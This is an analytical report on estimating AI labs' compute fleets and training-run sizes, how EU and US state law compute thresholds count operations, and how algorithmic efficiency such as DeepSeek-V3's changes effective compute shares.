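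1. It decides what the 1.9 GW covers. Epoch AI thinks there is a 90 percent chance that OpenAI meant the power drawn by its computing equipment. Otherwise OpenAI meant the whole facility, including cooling, and the equipment's share would be smaller by a factor of 1.1 to 1.7. After allowing for this, for rounding and for mistakes in OpenAI's own figure, Epoch AI gets about 1,950 megawatts (MW), with a range from 1,441 to 2,291.
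2. It works out which chips OpenAI probably has. OpenAI mostly rents Nvidia chips on long contracts, so Epoch AI assumes that the chips it added each year match what Nvidia was selling, after a delay of half a quarter to two quarters for installation.
3. It divides the power among those chips. With its share of servers and other equipment, an H100 takes about 1,450 watts, so a megawatt supports about 690 of them. The newer GB200 takes about 2,090 watts but does the work of 2.53 H100s, so a megawatt of GB200s is worth about 1,210 H100-equivalents.

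OpenAI's probable mix comes to about 890 H100-equivalents per megawatt, or 1.74 million in total.

The estimate depends heavily on the mix of chips, and also on what the 1.9 GW measures. With the same power, OpenAI would have 1.3 million H100-equivalents if all its chips were H100s and 2.4 million if they were all GB200s. If the 1.9 GW is not the equipment's own power, the total is only just over 1 million, and Epoch AI takes this surprisingly low result as a reason to doubt that reading.

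Epoch AI also estimated OpenAI's compute from its reported spending on cloud computing, which was $6.8 billion in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. This gives 1.64 million H100-equivalents for the end of 2025, very close to the estimate based on power. The estimates for the end of 2024 differ more, at 506,000 from spending and 384,000 from power. Epoch AI trusts the power-based estimate more because OpenAI disclosed its power directly and for specific dates. Estimating the fleet on 31 December from a year's spending requires assumptions about prices and how spending grew during the year.

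### Conflicting evidence about Anthropic

Anthropic has not published its power capacity, so Epoch AI relies mainly on a memo in which OpenAI told investors that Anthropic had about 1.4 GW at the end of 2025. This is about 75 percent of OpenAI's own figure. Epoch AI allows for anything from 1.0 to 1.9 GW. If OpenAI slanted the number, it probably understated its competitor's capacity, since it was trying to impress its own investors.

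Anthropic's chips are also more varied than OpenAI's. Epoch AI estimates that slightly over half of the power went to Trainium2, an Amazon chip that yields about 754 H100-equivalents per megawatt. The rest went to Nvidia and Google chips, which yield about 977. The weighted average is 865 per megawatt, so 1,377 MW gives 1.19 million H100-equivalents. An error in the Trainium2 share would have a fairly small effect, because raising the share from 20 to 80 percent lowers the total only from 1.3 million to 1.11 million.

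Anthropic's reported spending suggests a much smaller fleet. It spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing in 2025, 42 percent of what OpenAI spent. If its capacity had also been 42 percent of OpenAI's, it would have had about 730,000 H100-equivalents, below the low end of Epoch AI's interval.

I would expect the memo to be nearer the truth for the end of the year, and the best reason is a physical one.

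Amazon's Project Rainier campus in Indiana, built for Anthropic, had around 700,000 Trainium2 chips by then, equal to 470,000 H100s. Another Amazon site in Mississippi has about 200,000 H100-equivalents, and at least one industry analyst attributes it to Anthropic. If both sites were Anthropic's, a total of 730,000 H100-equivalents would leave only about 60,000 for the Nvidia and Google chips that Anthropic also rented in large numbers. The 42 percent could still be a fair measure of 2025 as a whole if much of Anthropic's capacity arrived late in the year.

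Estimates from spending depend heavily on the price of compute. Epoch AI estimates a developer's H100-equivalents by dividing its yearly rate of spending by the yearly price of one H100-equivalent, which is the hourly price times 8,760 hours. Epoch had no power figure for Anthropic for the end of 2024, so it used estimated spending of $3.58 billion a year and a price of $1.95 an hour, which gave 209,000 H100-equivalents.

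Prices have since spread out. Epoch AI estimates that Meta could rent capacity for $1.20 to $1.50 an hour on long contracts in 2025. In a deal that began in October 2026, Google pays SpaceX $920 million a month for the equivalent of about 280,000 H100s, or about $4.50 an hour per H100. Anyone who applied one of these prices to the other contract would be wrong by a factor of three or more.

Anthropic's recent compute spending covers capacity bought at very different prices. It spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023, by You's figures, and $9.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to 钛媒体's *Anthropic第三季度算力及基础设施支出达99亿美元，占营收58%* (2026), a Chinese business news report. The same report says $5 billion of the 2026 figure went to short-term capacity, at much higher prices than Anthropic pays under multi-year agreements. If the long-term price was $2 an hour and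 the short-term price $4, the $9.9 billion would have paid for about 1.7 million H100-equivalents for the quarter. Assuming $2 for all of it would give 2.2 million, about a third too many.

### Labs inside larger companies

For Google DeepMind and Meta, the company's total chips are easier to estimate than the share its AI lab uses. Epoch AI estimates that Google owned about 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, of which 69 percent were installed and running. Google has said that about half of its AI compute serves its cloud business. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind accounts for 35 percent of that half, mainly because cloud customers use its Gemini models, and 57 percent of the other half. That averages to 46 percent of the running chips, or 1.58 million H100-equivalents.

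Some evidence supports these guesses. Alphabet, Google's parent, reported spending $16.8 billion in 2025 in a category that is mostly shared AI research, almost as much as OpenAI's $19 billion research budget. SemiAnalysis, an industry research firm, estimated that DeepMind's training alone took about 40 percent of Google's compute. Epoch AI finds that estimate hard to reconcile with Google's statement about its cloud business, because adding consumer use of Gemini to the 40 percent could leave no compute for Google's other AI systems.

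Meta has disclosed even less. Epoch AI estimates the lab's share of Meta's running fleet at 33 to 80 percent, a range it calls "pretty rough". SpaceXAI has the narrowest interval of the five because most of its chips were in two well-documented data centers. The main uncertainty is whether part of a second group of chips at Colossus 2 was already running on 31 December.

### Anthropic's December 2026 disclosure

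Outsiders can rarely check their estimates against a developer's own figures. They could partly do so on 4 December 2026, when Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, and Sam McCandlish, one of its co-founders, said that most of the Claude models released that year had used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, many of them considerably less, and that public estimates had typically been too high. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes the figure as the compute for a single training run.

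Anthropic had told the writer Ethan Mollick much earlier that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10²⁶ FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, according to a note by Mollick quoted in Willison (2025). At Heim and Koessler's 2024 price of about $70 million for 10²⁶ FLOP, that cost suggests several times 10²⁵ FLOP. But Anthropic also said that future models would be much bigger, so it was reasonable to expect the models of 2026 to be well above 10²⁶ FLOP.

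Nesov's guess of 3 × 10²⁶ for Opus 4.x now looks at least three times too high, if those models are among the ones Anthropic meant. In backslashN's thread, Nesov revised it:

| | Earlier guess | Revised guess |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters in use per token | 650 billion | 450 billion |
| Training tokens per parameter | 120 | 60 |
| Precision | 8-bit | 16-bit |
| Implied training compute | 3.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 7.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
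| Hardware, in H100s | 50,000 | 25,000 |

The number of operations falls by a factor of four, but the amount of hardware falls only by half, because 16-bit operations take about twice as long as 8-bit ones on an H100. To keep the smaller model consistent with Anthropic's prices, Nesov also had to assume that Anthropic's chips run it at around 40 percent of their rated performance instead of 60 to 70 percent.

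None of the new inputs came from Anthropic. Nesov chose a combination that fits under the new ceiling, but others would fit too. The revision mostly shows that prices alone were not enough to distinguish between two estimates that differ by a factor of four.

### Which models the statement leaves open

"Most" allows exceptions, which could be the models that matter most. Nesov thinks the statement probably covers Opus 4.5 to 4.8 and possibly Opus 5.0. The statement is also consistent with Anthropic having used more than 10²⁶ FLOP for each of its largest models, Mythos and Fable, and probably for Opus 5.5. Nesov supposes, for illustration, that Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 16-bit. The next large pretraining run, which Anthropic has put off until January 2027, might take 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

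Anthropic also has three unreleased models, from August, September and November 2026, and an upper limit stated for its released models doesn't apply to them. So anyone who wants to compare developers by their largest training runs still has no figure or upper limit for Anthropic.

It can also be hard to say where one model's training ends and another's begins. Nesov suspects that both Anthropic and OpenAI keep pretraining existing models and release them as new versions, and that Opus 4.8 may have learned partly from Mythos 5 through distillation. If so, the compute behind Opus 4.8 could be below or far above 10²⁶ FLOP, depending on whether one counts Mythos's training.

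The disclosure is no evidence against Epoch AI's estimate of Anthropic's fleet. If each of its 1.19 million H100-equivalents ran as fast as Meta's H100s did, the fleet could perform 10²⁶ operations in about 58 hours and about 1.5 × 10²⁸, or 150 times as many, in a year. Anthropic could easily have had a fleet of that size and trained every model on a small part of it, while using the rest to serve customers and run experiments. An estimate of a training run's size based on fleet size could therefore be wrong by a factor of ten even if the fleet estimate is correct.

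### Whether errors cancel in a share

A compute share can be accurate even if every estimate behind it is wrong. Let k(i) be the factor by which outsiders overestimate developer i, so that k(i) = 3 means their estimate is three times too high. The share they calculate is

k(i) × C(i) / (k(1) × C(1) + k(2) × C(2) + … + k(n) × C(n))

If outside estimates are wrong by the same factor for every developer, the factor cancels and the estimated shares are correct. Suppose outsiders estimate that two developers each used 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which gives each 50 percent of their combined compute. If both really used 10²⁶, each still has 50 percent. If one used 10²⁶ and the other did use 3 × 10²⁶, the first developer's true share is 25 percent.

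If an estimator applies the same wrong assumption about utilisation or the best ratio of tokens to parameters to every developer, all the estimates will be off in the same direction. Other errors affect only one or two companies' estimates. If Google and Meta both give their AI labs less compute than Epoch AI estimates, the comparison between those two labs may still hold, but OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceXAI all have larger shares than estimated. Across the interval for DeepMind's compute alone, its share of the five labs' total ranges from 18 to 36 percent.

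Anthropic's case suggests that errors in outside estimates of training compute may be uneven across developers. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that McCandlish believes Anthropic trains its models more efficiently than its competitors, while acknowledging that it can't see their figures. If that is right, anyone who infers a model's training compute from its capabilities will overestimate Anthropic's compute by more than its rivals'. Nesov worked from prices instead of capabilities, so this bias doesn't necessarily explain that guess.

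Correcting the estimate for only one developer can change its share a lot. With Epoch AI's estimate of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Grok 4 and Nesov's original estimate of 3 × 10²⁶ for Opus 4.x, Anthropic's model accounts for 38 percent of the two models' combined compute. With the revised estimate of 7.3 × 10²⁵, it accounts for 13 percent. If the estimate for Grok 4 were also four times too high, the share of Anthropic's model would return to about 37 percent. But Epoch AI and Nesov made their estimates separately, and there is no particular reason to expect the same error in both.

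Voluntary disclosure may make this worse. A developer can lower its estimated share by publishing its true compute if outsiders have overestimated it, but has reason to stay silent if they have underestimated it. McCandlish says that publishing hurts Anthropic competitively, so a smaller share is probably not its only motive. The incentive would be much stronger if shares determined who pays for a catastrophe, and nearly all voluntary corrections would then be downward.

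## What the legal thresholds count and what they say about shares

Laws in Europe and the United States require developers to compare their training compute with a fixed threshold. The laws don't require developers to publish their totals, though doing so would remove much of the guesswork in estimating compute shares. They do define what to count, and some regulators can get figures that outsiders can't.

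### From a revoked US order to the EU's AI Act

The first compute threshold to take effect was in Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in October 2023. It required developers to report to the federal government on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. President Trump revoked the order on taking office. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which also had a compute threshold, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. According to the law journal article *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, fine-tuning a covered model with more than 3 × 10²⁵ operations would have created a new covered model under the bill, while less fine-tuning would have created only a "derivative" of the old one.

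The EU's AI Act sets its compute threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP, a tenth of the order's, but compute is not the whole legal test. The Act classifies a general-purpose model as having "systemic risk" if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes that a model has such capabilities once its training compute passes 10²⁵ FLOP (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining frontier model*). The provider can contest this presumption, and the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold if it is capable enough. The provider of a model with systemic risk must test it, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft.

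The Commission's July 2025 guidelines use 10²³ FLOP as a rough sign that a model which generates text, images or video is general-purpose. Under the guidelines, providers have two weeks to notify the Commission after crossing 10²⁵ FLOP. A company that modifies someone else's model also normally becomes a provider itself if the modification takes more than a third of the original model's training compute. For an original trained with 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, that threshold would be 10²⁶ FLOP, over three times what SB 1047 would have allowed.

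### The state laws at 10²⁶

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations. Anyone who has trained such a model, or started to, is a "frontier developer". According to the National Law Review, a frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

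All frontier developers must publish a transparency report when they deploy a new or substantially modified frontier model. Large frontier developers must also publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, which a California State Assembly analysis of the bill describes as risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The law doesn't prescribe how safe a model has to be, so crossing the compute threshold mainly obliges a developer to explain its practices publicly.

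New York's RAISE Act, as amended in March 2026, has the same 10²⁶ threshold and $500 million revenue test. It takes effect in January 2027, and The Paypers reported in *New York RAISE Act* (2026) that developers will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, while California generally allows 15 days. The same article describes Illinois's SB 315 as a similar law. Its main addition is an annual independent audit of large frontier developers from 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), calls this the first such requirement in any state.

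The state laws resemble each other because of which bills passed. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules, finds that the most demanding state bills failed, while modest ones close to what the industry already did became law.

### One model, three totals

The laws differ on which operations count toward the total. The AI Act counts everything meant to improve the model before deployment, and gives pretraining, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning as examples. RL isn't named but clearly fits the description. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that SB 53 counts the original training run plus any later fine-tuning, RL or other "material modifications". Synthetic data generation isn't on that list. Neither law counts the compute customers use to run the finished model.

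Suppose developer A uses 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP for pretraining a model, 3 × 10²⁵ for RL and 1.5 × 10²⁵ for generating synthetic data. Developer B uses 12 × 10²⁵ FLOP, all for pretraining.

| What counts | A's model | B's model | A's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 6 × 10²⁵ | 12 × 10²⁵ | 33% |
| Pretraining and RL | 9 × 10²⁵ | 12 × 10²⁵ | 43% |
| Pretraining, RL and synthetic data | 10.5 × 10²⁵ | 12 × 10²⁵ | 47% |

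Both models are far above the EU's threshold on any of these counts. Including synthetic data moves A's model from just under California's threshold of 10²⁶ to above it, so the California law applies to the model only if synthetic data is counted.

The AI Act's total also stops at deployment, while California's grows with each material modification. If a developer trains a model with 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP and then gives it two updates of 2 × 10²⁵ each, the model reaches 1.1 × 10²⁶ and crosses California's threshold, even though no single stage does. This could matter a lot if Nesov is right that Anthropic and OpenAI keep pretraining old models and release them under new names.

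### Why crossing a line gives no share

A model is either above or below a threshold. A developer with ten models above it has the same status as a developer with one, and a model trained with 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP has the same status as one trained with 10²⁷.

Knowing which developers have crossed a threshold therefore leaves a wide range of possible shares. Suppose five developers each have one model above 10²⁶ FLOP, and no one has gone beyond 10²⁷. One developer's share of the five models' total compute could be anywhere from about 2 percent (1/41, if its model is near 10²⁶ and the other four are at 10²⁷) to about 71 percent (10/14, if the positions are reversed).

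Publishing the totals would solve this, but neither SB 53 nor the AI Act requires it. The public can learn that a model is covered but not how far its training compute exceeds the threshold.

At least in Europe, regulators could calculate each developer's share of final training compute far more accurately than Epoch AI or Nesov can. The AI Act requires providers to keep technical documentation that includes the computing resources used for training, for instance as a number of floating-point operations, and the EU's AI Office can request it. The Office would need to collect these figures for every covered model under one counting rule. Even then, it couldn't calculate shares of R&D compute, because a model's total excludes experiments and failed runs that don't feed into it. It would also have no figures for models that developers keep for their own use and never place on the EU market.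 And it has to keep trade secrets confidential, so the shares might never become public.

Independent evaluators could be in much the same position. In a June 2026 policy framework, Anthropic (2026) proposes that developers hire evaluators who would see unredacted risk reports and have access to the most capable models. The evaluators could publish their criticisms, but not confidential details such as a model's architecture, cost or size.

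California's Department of Technology reviews the definitions in the state's frontier AI law every year. The criteria in its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* include whether people other than the developer can verify who is covered, whether the definition is simple, and whether a developer can apply it before training begins. Training compute does well on the last two, but outsiders' difficulties with Anthropic's models suggest that it does badly on the first.

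### How many models will cross

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many released models would exceed the fixed thresholds by the end of 2028. They first projected the total compute available for AI, with a median growth rate of about 4.1× per year. This rate is an average of two estimates, 3.4× and 6.3×, with the lower one weighted three times as heavily. They then assigned 40 percent of the total to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30 percent in 2027 and 2028.

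The last step was to divide the training compute among models of different sizes. In data from 2017 to 2023, models ten times larger received roughly 8 to 13 times as much compute in total, so most of the compute always went to models near the largest size. In 2023, models within a factor of ten of the largest accounted for 90 percent of the compute. Kumar and Manning assumed that this pattern would continue and ran many simulations with different values for the uncertain inputs.

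| Line | Models in April 2025 | Median forecast for end of 2028 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP | about 30 | 165 | 103–306 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 2 | 81 | 45–148 |

The number of new models over each threshold also rises every year. A regulator that hired enough staff for the 30 or so models of 2025 would soon be understaffed.

The number of models the laws cover may differ from these forecasts. Some of the models will never be offered in Europe, and the AI Act may not apply to some image and video generators, but companies that heavily modify existing models could add to the number. Kumar and Manning also warn that the forecasts are probably too low, especially for models well behind the frontier, because their data includes only notable models.

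The 40 percent assumption may be too high. OpenAI's final training runs probably took less than a quarter of its compute in 2025, and Anthropic has kept most of its 2026 models under 10²⁶ FLOP while its spending has grown greatly. If other labs have done the same, the forecast for the 10²⁶ threshold is the more doubtful of the two.

### Lines that move with the largest run

Kumar and Manning also consider a threshold set relative to the largest training run so far, for example at a tenth of its compute. This would cover a median of 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, with a 90 percent interval of 6 to 35. Regulators' workload would be much steadier than under a fixed threshold.

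If Grok 4 is the largest run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a threshold set at a tenth of the largest run would currently be 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. It would cover Claude Opus 4.x if Nesov's revised guess of 7.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP is right, whereas a 10²⁶ FLOP threshold would not. It would also be slightly more informative about shares, since every covered model would have at least a tenth of the largest model's compute.

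But a relative threshold only moves up. If one company trains a model with 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP, the threshold rises to 2 × 10²⁶ and models below that are no longer regulated, although they are no safer than before. Applying the rule also requires knowing the size of the largest run, and the company that trained it may have the most reason not to disclose it.

Another option is to base the threshold on something other than compute. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that labs set common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements, and not cross each limit until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. These limits would be voluntary commitments rather than laws. Kaplan welcomed the idea but thinks using loss has its own drawbacks.

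### The dispute over 10²⁵

Anthropic's June 2026 framework would lower the American compute threshold to the European one, 10²⁵ FLOP. It would cover developers that train models with more compute than that and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A government agency would review the criteria at least once a year. Anthropic expects that dangerous models may take less compute to train in future, in which case a threshold based on capabilities might make more sense.

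In October a bill that Anthropic had written began circulating in Congress. In a post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected that the bill would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley and damage startups. Amodei then published a letter calling for federal regulation. Terry (2026) says in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that the letter got a chilly reception outside Anthropic.

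Sacks returned to the subject on 30 November. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), he argued that leading models take around 10²⁷ FLOP to train, about 100 times the proposed cutoff, so rules meant for frontier models would also apply to developers of much weaker ones. He also argued that large companies could absorb the cost of compliance more easily than small ones.

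The factor of 100 now looks too large for current models in general. Four days later Anthropic disclosed that most of its 2026 models had used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, so for those models the gap is less than a factor of ten. Some models may have used 10²⁷ FLOP, and the next generation very likely will, but the largest run in Epoch AI's database used half that.

The worry about small firms is better founded, at least for a threshold based on compute alone. Many startups can afford a run of 10²⁵ FLOP, at Heim and Koessler's 2024 price of about $7 million. But under the June framework, a startup with $50 million in revenue and $200 million in research spending would be exempt no matter how much compute it used. The harder cases are established software companies that train their own model and sell products that include AI. How many of these companies the framework would cover depends on what counts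 as "AI-derived" revenue, which it doesn't define.

Sacks also suggests that the rule would favour established labs like Anthropic. It might, but the lower threshold would burden Anthropic too. A threshold of 10²⁶ exempts most of the models Anthropic released this year, while one of 10²⁵ probably exempts few of the larger ones.

### What a 10²⁶ line misses

A developer that trains three models in a year with 9, 8 and 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP uses 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP in total. It is still not a frontier developer under SB 53, because the law applies its 10²⁶ threshold to each model separately. Its revenue makes no difference, because the $500 million test only separates large frontier developers from other frontier developers. Even with $50 billion in annual revenue and the best models in the world, it would have no obligations under this law.

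SB 53 covers anyone who "has trained, or initiated the training of" a frontier model, so one large model is enough, and a large run counts as soon as it starts. The developer doesn't have to release the model. A company that trains a 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP teacher model for internal use and sells only small models distilled from it would still be a frontier developer.

Anthropic therefore probably stays covered, because even if Mythos and Fable took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, starting the larger run planned for January 2027 would be enough. But frontier developers have to publish transparency reports only for their frontier models, so SB 53 would not require one for Opus 4.8 if that model took 7.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. So for the biggest labs, the law mainly fails to cover individual models, but it might not apply to a very efficient newcomer at all.

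backslashN sees a wider problem for international agreements that rely on monitoring compute. One such proposal, called Plan A, assumes that governments could watch every cluster big enough to make use of the latest algorithms, which would make it safe to publish those algorithms. If frontier models need less than 10²⁶ FLOP, dangerous ones may soon be within reach of clusters that nobody is watching.

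### Compute alone, or compute as a filter

When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he questioned whether the law should depend on the cost and number of computations rather than on a system's actual risks. He then asked a group of experts for advice, and they published the California Report on Frontier AI Policy in 2025. The report compares thresholds based on the developer's characteristics, the cost of building a model, the model's capabilities and its effects once people use it. It describes training compute as the most attractive cost measure but advises against relying on it alone, because it is a weak indicator of a model's effects and can become outdated as methods change.

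SB 53 follows this advice only in part. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) traces the law's general approach to the report, in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose evidence about them, and the government checks. But SB 53 adds only a revenue test to compute when deciding who is covered, and revenue is no better a sign of danger than compute. California's latest proposals go further. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announces recommendations for baseline standards that all AI companies would have to follow, with independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. If "all" is meant literally, those standards wouldn't depend on a FLOP figure.

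Defenders of thresholds, including Heim and Koessler, usually argue that a filter doesn't have to be exact, because later tests can clear harmless models. The Transformer article *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, written soon after the veto, points out that without a threshold, regulators would have to demand expensive tests of every new model, which would hurt startups most. Other possible filters, such as the number of users, are less closely related to capability, and many can't be measured until after release.

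None of this does much to answer the complaint that thresholds miss dangerous models, because a model below the compute threshold never gets tested. Transformer assumed that the most capable language models would still be the ones trained with the most compute. Anthropic says that some of its models below 10²⁶ FLOP advanced the frontier in 2026. That favours combining a lower threshold with a revenue or spending test, which is roughly what Anthropic proposes. The lower threshold would miss fewer capable models, and the second test would spare small companies.

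Neither kind of threshold would be a good basis for dividing costs. Suppose only developers with a model above 10²⁶ FLOP had to share the damages from a catastrophe, in proportion to their largest runs, and three of them had runs of 1.1, 3 and 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The developer with the smallest run would owe 12 percent. If it had trained its model with 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP instead, it would owe nothing.

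## Correcting for algorithmic efficiency

Legal thresholds and simple compute shares treat every developer's operations as equally productive. They aren't, and the usual correction is to multiply training compute by algorithmic efficiency. The product is effective compute:

E = A × C

Here C is training compute, and A is the developer's efficiency relative to a fixed reference, such as the best published training method of some past year. If A is 4, the developer gets as much capability from 10²⁵ FLOP as the reference method would get from 4 × 10²⁵. Cotra (2026) says in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic sometimes calls discoveries that raise A "compute multipliers".

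The corrected share of developer i is

A(i) × C(i) / (A(1) × C(1) + A(2) × C(2) + … + A(n) × C(n))

Suppose three developers train models with 6, 3 and 1 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which gives them raw shares of 60, 30 and 10 percent. If their efficiencies relative to a reference method are 1, 2 and 4, their effective compute is 6, 6 and 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and their shares become 37.5, 37.5 and 25 percent. A different reference method would multiply all three efficiencies by the same number, so the shares wouldn't change.

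Algorithmic efficiency (A) and training compute (C) have to follow the same counting rule. If C leaves out the compute a developer spent generating synthetic data, the benefit of that data shows up as a higher A. The product of A and C may still be right, but part of the apparent efficiency is uncounted compute.

### What makes training more efficient

Developers can raise A by changing the network's architecture, or structure, or by choosing and cleaning the training data better. They can also improve the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts a model's parameters in response to its errors, and other training settings, such as the parameters' starting values and the size of the adjustments at each stage of training.

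Some valuable engineering leaves A unchanged. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* puts hardware-specific work, such as storing numbers with fewer bits and splitting a training run across many chips, in a separate category. Chips keep getting faster and training runs keep spreading over more of them, so developers need a lot of this work just to stop utilisation from falling. It makes each operation cheaper but doesn't get more capability out of it. A developer that does this work well can afford more operations, which C already counts.

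### DeepSeek-V3

The best-known case of high efficiency is a Chinese model from December 2024. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives enough detail to compare it with Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta had released five months earlier. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them on each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × (3.7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.48 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

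| | Llama 3.1 405B | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters used per token | 405 billion | 37 billion |
| Training tokens | 15.6 trillion | 14.8 trillion |
| Pretraining compute | 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Pretraining chip-hours | about 26 million | 2.7 million |

The chip-hours for Llama follow from the speed Meta achieved, about 400 trillion operations per second per chip. DeepSeek published its own figure.

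DeepSeek-V3 used about a twelfth of Llama's compute. DeepSeek reports that it did better overall than any other open-source model, including Llama, and about as well as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It scored 88.5 percent on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, 75.9 percent on MMLU-Pro, a harder version, and 59.1 percent on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. If DeepSeek-V3 and Llama were equally capable, DeepSeek's algorithmic efficiency, A, was about 12 times Meta's. DeepSeek-V3 would then account for half of the two models' combined effective compute, compared with 8 percent of their raw compute.

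Much of the saving came from an architecture called mixture-of-experts, in which a router sends each token to a few of the model's many small subnetworks, or experts. A dense model with 671 billion parameters would have needed 18 times as much compute to train on the same text. This ratio overstates what the architecture saved, because the dense model would also have been more capable.

Mixture-of-experts models can fail if the router keeps choosing the same few experts, leaving the others undertrained. Developers usually prevent this by penalizing uneven use in the training objective, but a large penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek relied mainly on a simpler correction. After each training step, it made overloaded experts slightly less likely to be chosen and underloaded ones slightly more likely. It also trained the model to predict more than one token ahead, which lets it learn more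 from the same text.

DeepSeek did most of the arithmetic in 8-bit precision and kept the most sensitive parts in higher precision. In tests on two smaller models, the loss stayed within 0.25 percent of the loss from 16-bit training. This saved chip time but didn't reduce the number of operations, so it didn't raise A.

Even the time saved is hard to see from outside. Dividing 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the chip-hours gives about 340 trillion operations per second per chip, slightly slower than Meta's 16-bit training. A likely reason is communication between chips. DeepSeek used H800s, a version of the H100 with slower links, and spread the model's experts over many chips. DeepSeek found that communication would have taken about as long as computation, so it designed a schedule in which the two overlap.

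### The $5.6 million figure

DeepSeek put the cost of training at $5.576 million, which is 2.788 million chip-hours multiplied by an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour. This includes the short stages after pretraining. At the same price, Llama's pretraining would have cost about $53 million.

The $5.6 million figure for training DeepSeek-V3 excludes earlier research and smaller experiments on architectures, algorithms and data. It also excludes salaries and the training of DeepSeek's R1 models, from which DeepSeek-V3 learned some of its reasoning through distillation. The official run used 2,048 chips for less than two months. Renting them for a full year would have cost $36 million, and a company that does research needs chips all year. So $5.6 million is a fair estimate of the cost of repeating the run once someone has worked out how to do it, but a poor measure of what it cost to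 develop the efficient methods.

Later models made DeepSeek-V3 look less exceptional. Meta switched to mixture-of-experts for Llama 4 in 2025, and some of Anthropic's frontier models of 2026 used at most 30 times the compute of DeepSeek-V3. Efficient training had become normal at companies with far more chips, and having less compute remained a serious disadvantage. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes that in 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined.

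### How fast efficiency grows

One can measure progress in algorithms by how quickly the compute needed for a given level of capability falls. But compute and algorithms have improved together, so it is hard to tell which of them made a new model better.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, began by putting 179 models on a single scale of capability, using 1,324 results from 38 benchmarks. They assumed that a model's score on a benchmark rises along an S-shaped curve as its capability overtakes the benchmark's difficulty. Epoch AI uses the same approach for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). They then related capability to compute:

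capability = k × ln(C) + b

The number k describes how much capability a developer gains from more compute, and b describes the quality of its algorithms. The right-hand side equals k × ln(C × e^(b/k)), so in this model A is e^(b/k).

To estimate k, Ho and colleagues used three families of Llama models. Meta trained models of different sizes within each family using the same methods, so differences in capability should come from compute alone. The average k was 0.168. With k fixed, they could calculate b for every model. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year, and e^(0.297/0.168) is about 6. A developer could therefore reach the same capability a year later with about a sixth of the compute.

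If training compute grows 5× a year, as Epoch AI estimates, and b rises by 0.297 a year, capability should rise by 0.168 × ln(5) + 0.297 ≈ 0.57 units a year, which is close to the observed rate of 0.55.

The uncertainty is very large, mainly because of k. The estimated efficiency gain is 5× a year using the first Llama family, 4× using the second and 20× using the third. With statistical error included, the range is 1× to 50×. Ho and colleagues doubt the third result but had no strong reason to drop it. Their central estimate rises to 9× when they track the models with the best algorithms at each date instead of the most capable models.

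Whitfill, Snodin and Becker estimate in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) that algorithmic efficiency grows about 3.5× a year. They measured capability by time horizon, the length of the tasks a model can complete, based on how long the tasks take people. Time horizon rose with training compute at about the same rate within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, even though the two developers used different algorithms. This gives some support for treating k as a constant. But Epoch AI warns in *The least understood driver of AI progress* that relaxing the assumptions behind such estimates could change some of them by nearly a factor of ten.

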